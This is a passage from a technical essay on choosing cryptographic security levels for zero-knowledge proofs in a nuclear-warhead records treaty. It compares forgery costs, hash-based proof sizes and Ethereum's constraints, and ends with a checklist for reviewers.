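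EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* reports that Vitalik Buterin thinks BLS12-381 may be within the capabilities of nation-states and no longer in a "comfortable security range". If that means the national effort could break it today, the curve has at most 102 bits of security. That is 15 to 24 bits below the published estimates and at least 62 bits short of the requirement.

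The states could look for a larger pairing-friendly curve, but no one outside the companies and agencies involved knows how the new attack scales with curve size, so no one else can calculate how large the curve should be. A quantum computer would also break the larger curve. The two states should instead use a proof system with no setup secret, which also removes the need for a setup ceremony.

The signatures on the records should not depend on elliptic curves either. 品傳媒's *以太坊leanVM完成形式化驗證 後量子轉型目標提前至2028年底* (2026) reports that Ethereum plans to replace its 96-byte validator signatures with hash-based ones of about 3,000 bytes. Signatures of that size for all 110 million records would take up about 330 GB.

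### Which assumptions matter most

| Input | Value used | Where it comes from | Plausible range | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of hashing | $266,000 for 2^80 | Market price, December 2026 | Up to twice as much | 1 bit |
| Opponent's budget | $1 trillion | Assumption | $10 billion to $1 trillion | 7 bits |
| Time for a forgery | One week or unlimited | Treaty rules | One week to unlimited | 9 bits |
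| Growth to 2056 | 17 bits | Extrapolation | 13 to 23 bits | 10 bits |
| Tolerated chance | 1 in a million | Choice by the two states | 1 in a thousand to 1 in a billion | 20 bits |
| Targets per search | 1 or 2^27 | System design | 1 to 2^27 | 27 bits |
| Better attacks on hashes | 25 bits | Judgment from past breaks | 0 to 48 bits | 48 bits |

The opponent's budget takes the most intelligence work to estimate but makes little difference. Better attacks matter most and are the hardest to predict. The upper end of the range for them, 48 bits, is how much collision security MD5 lost. The same loss would leave SHA-384 with 144 bits of collision security, while the national effort could compute only 2^110 hashes in a week in 2056.

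The states control several of the other large items. They can remove 27 bits by adding a record number to each hash and about nine by having inspectors supply a fresh number. Asking questions live reduces the requirement for the final stage of a proof from 139 bits to 47, and this 92-bit reduction is larger than all the uncertainty about budgets and growth combined.

The effects in the table depend on one another. For example, if the states agree to review the parameters every ten years, the uncertainty about growth shrinks for proofs and new commitments, but not for records the other side has already stored.

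### What the extra bits cost

The next table gives the size of a hash-based proof over 2^25 rows, about the right number for the 23 million constraints of a warhead update. It assumes a code rate of 1/2, proven security levels and 20 bits of grinding except where noted. The sizes include only the Merkle paths, before any compression.

| Design | Queries | Size of one proof | All proofs over 30 years |
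|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits, 32-byte hashes | 193 | 2.2 MB | 240 TB |
| 128 bits, 32-byte hashes | 261 | 2.9 MB | 320 TB |
| 140 bits, 48-byte hashes | 290 | 4.9 MB | 540 TB |
| 140 bits, 48-byte hashes, 50 bits of grinding | 217 | 3.7 MB | 400 TB |
| 47 bits from live queries, 48-byte hashes, no grinding | 114 | 1.9 MB | 210 TB |

Going from 128 bits to 140 makes a forgery 4,096 times as expensive and adds 220 TB to the archive, mostly because the hashes are longer. If storage costs $30 a terabyte, storing one copy of the extra data costs $6,600.

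Extra queries hardly affect proving time, because the prover only looks up values it has already computed. The larger field slows proving more. To give the step that combines the columns more than 140 bits of security, the verifier would draw its random numbers from a field with p^6 elements instead of p^4, where p is the 31-bit prime in OpenVM. By the ordinary method, one multiplication in the larger field takes 36 small multiplications instead of 16. Since only part of the prover's work uses this field, proving time should rise by less than a factor of 2.25. The longer hashes inside each record also add work. Judging by the number of blocks and rounds, the SHA-384 half of each tree node takes about two thirds more computation than SHA-256 did.

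The designer can make the proofs smaller by accepting a longer proving time. A code rate of 1/16 would reduce the queries from 290 to 132, but the prover would compute and hash codewords eight times as long. Grinding is a better option here. A Bitcoin miner can do 50 bits of grinding in about four seconds, so one machine would need roughly half a day to handle one stage of all 10,000 daily proofs.

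Verification takes very little computing time. Checking 290 queries takes about 100,000 hash evaluations, or a hundredth of a second on a processor core that does ten million a second. A day's proofs would take less than two minutes. *WHIR* (Arnon, Chiesa and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof test that a verifier can usually check in a few hundred microseconds, where others take several milliseconds. That speedup is valuable for a blockchain on which thousands of computers check every proof, but inspectors would barely notice it.

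### Can a treaty afford more than a blockchain?

The warhead system would need a proof every 8.6 seconds, while Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, or 7,200 a day. So the treaty can't justify a higher security level than a blockchain's by saying it needs only a few proofs, though it may still be able to wait longer for them.

The other limits are looser for the treaty than for Ethereum. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1* (Gold, 2025) sets out the Ethereum Foundation's requirements for proofs of Ethereum blocks. The prover must finish within 10 seconds for at least 99 percent of blocks, on equipment that costs at most $100,000 and draws at most 10 kilowatts, so that people can run it at home. Proofs must be no larger than 300 KiB because they have to spread across the network in about 1.5 seconds.

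A government faces none of these limits. It can buy twenty such machines for $2 million and send its proofs to one recipient over a private line. Sending proofs of 4.9 MB would require about 4.5 megabits a second, which is less than many home internet connections provide.

Proving has also become much faster since the warhead prototype. At about 37 minutes per update, including the preparation of inputs, 10,000 updates a day would require 260 of the prototype's servers. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* describes a trial in which eight graphics cards prove each block on an Ethereum test network. At seven seconds per proof, one set of eight cards could make 12,300 proofs a day. A warhead update is probably a smaller computation than a block, although the treaty's higher security level would offset some of the gain in speed.

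The argument's conclusion still holds, even though one of its premises does not. A treaty can accommodate 140 proven bits more easily than Ethereum can accommodate 128. However, if inspectors supply a fresh number and then give the honest side a day to finish its proof, a cheater also gets a day. An hour would be enough for a modern prover, and would reduce the computation a cheater could do by another 4.6 bits.

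### When more bits buy nothing

Some reviewers will object that a state would never attack the cryptography at these levels, and a simple cost comparison supports them. Suppose a state can hide a warhead at an undeclared site for $200 million. Hiding it in the records for ten years takes about 200 false proofs, so forgery is cheaper only if each proof costs less than $1 million. At December 2026 prices, forging a proof costs that much at a security level of about 81 bits. By 2056 the break-even level rises to about 95 bits. On this reasoning, a proven 100-bit system is already good enough, and any higher level protects against an attack that no sensible government would choose.

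Undeclared warheads are a gap in the treaty's verification. Perry and Zhukov draw each state's records from its internal inventory database (DIAMONDS in the United States, AICMS in Russia). They argue that a state would find it hard to keep a second, false database, because it might lose track of its own weapons and because satellites might expose the inconsistencies. This argument is plausible for thousands of weapons that move regularly, but much weaker for fifty that sit in one bunker. If inspections and intelligence would miss such a bunker one time in ten, reducing the chance of a forged proof from one in 4,096 to one in a million makes no noticeable difference to the treaty as a whole.

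A state could also cheat more cheaply by exploiting a software flaw. Rekt News' *Default Settings* describes how the security firm OtterSec found Frozen Heart flaws in six proof systems in late 2025 and early 2026. In a flaw of this type, a value is missing from the hash that generates the questions. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* (2026) reports a different flaw in a cryptocurrency worth about $60 million. The verifier used four values supplied by the prover without checking them against the trusted ones, so a cheater could prove any false statement. More queries or a longer hash would not fix either kind of flaw.

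An official could also give the other side a copy of the long-term key, which would expose the whole archive whether the key has 128 bits or 256. The states could reduce that risk by splitting the key between several officials or storing it in tamper-resistant hardware.

Baker and colleagues recommend that agreements on AI not rely on any single method. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in chips, devices that monitor the traffic between them, interviews with staff, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. Several of these would also help to catch a codebreaking programme. They say that the success of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. It would therefore be more likely to expose a national effort with 155 gigawatts of machines, which would need a great many accomplices, than a single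 mathematician who discovered a shortcut and needed hardly any.

The objection is right that a reviewer with limited time should look for flaws in the code before arguing about whether a proof needs 128 bits or 140. But that is a poor reason to choose smaller parameters, because the larger ones cost a few thousand dollars and take no money from inspections. The cost comparison also assumes that the attacker pays the published price. It works for one forged proof at a time, but fails for a long-term key or a setup secret, where one success repays its cost 110 million times over. A forgery also involves no trucks, guards or construction that a satellite could photograph.

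### A reviewer's checklist

1. **Attacks.** Has the designer listed every secret and every claim, with the state that gains from breaking it and the time it has?
2. **Unit of work.** Does each security level come with the operation it counts and the price of that operation?
3. **Opponent.** Does the calculation name a budget, and does it allow for growth until the secret stops mattering or inspectors have accepted the proof?
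4. **Targets.** Does every hash include a unique record number, and a fresh number from the inspectors near the beginning?
5. **Chance of success.** Does the designer give the probability that the opponent succeeds with its whole budget, using the squared formula for collisions?
6. **Proof level.** Is it proven, and can both states reproduce it with a shared calculator?
7. **Whole system.** Is there a written argument that covers the connections between components? Khovratovich and colleagues asked developers for an overview by 1 May 2026, full details by 1 September and a security argument by 1 December, so a vendor should have one by now.
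8. **Setup.** Does anything depend on secret numbers that somebody promised to destroy?
9. **Code.** Does the software hash every public value, and does the verifier check every value the prover supplies? Have reviewers tried to prove false statements, and run AI auditors on the code? Chaliasos and Pham needed only a very quick manual check to decide that their auditor's finding was worth sending to OpenVM's developers, but people still had to validate it and confirm that an attacker could exploit it.
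10. **Retirement.** When does each algorithm expire, what replaces it, and can the inspecting state insist on the change?

A reviewer should be suspicious of a claim of "128-bit security" without a unit of work, because it could refer to a key search, a collision or the chance that one proof is false. "The error is 2^−128" is also incomplete without a statement of how long the attacker computes.

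The most common problem is probably that conjectured security levels are presented as proven. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) states that the 128-bit guarantee of the systems in use "holds in full only if the conjectures do". The foundation has opened a public contest in which AI agents try to raise the proven level for one set of parameters to 128 bits, and a computer checks each proof. The results may eventually let a treaty use fewer queries, but the designer should wait for them before reducing the number.

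People can easily repeat a figure and leave out its condition. *WHIR for Ethereum* advertises proofs that are typically under 100 kilobytes at 128 bits, and states in the same sentence that this assumes a conjecture about codes up to their theoretical capacity. Researchers have since refuted conjectures of this type close to capacity. A sales document that gave the size and the 128 bits without the assumption would make such a proof look much better than the 4.9 MB proof above, even though it would be much less useful to an inspector.

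A missing retirement date is the easiest fault to spot. Ethereum researcher Justin Drake is targeting December 2028 for the network's move to post-quantum cryptography, but 品傳媒 stresses that this is a goal, not a promise. When Buterin questioned BLS12-381 a month later, EconoTimes noted that neither the curve's successor nor the deadline for replacing it had been decided. A blockchain's developers can settle such matters among themselves in an emergency, but two hostile states would have to negotiate the change while one of them might be benefiting from the delay. The treaty should therefore specify the retirement dates and replacements before either state signs it.
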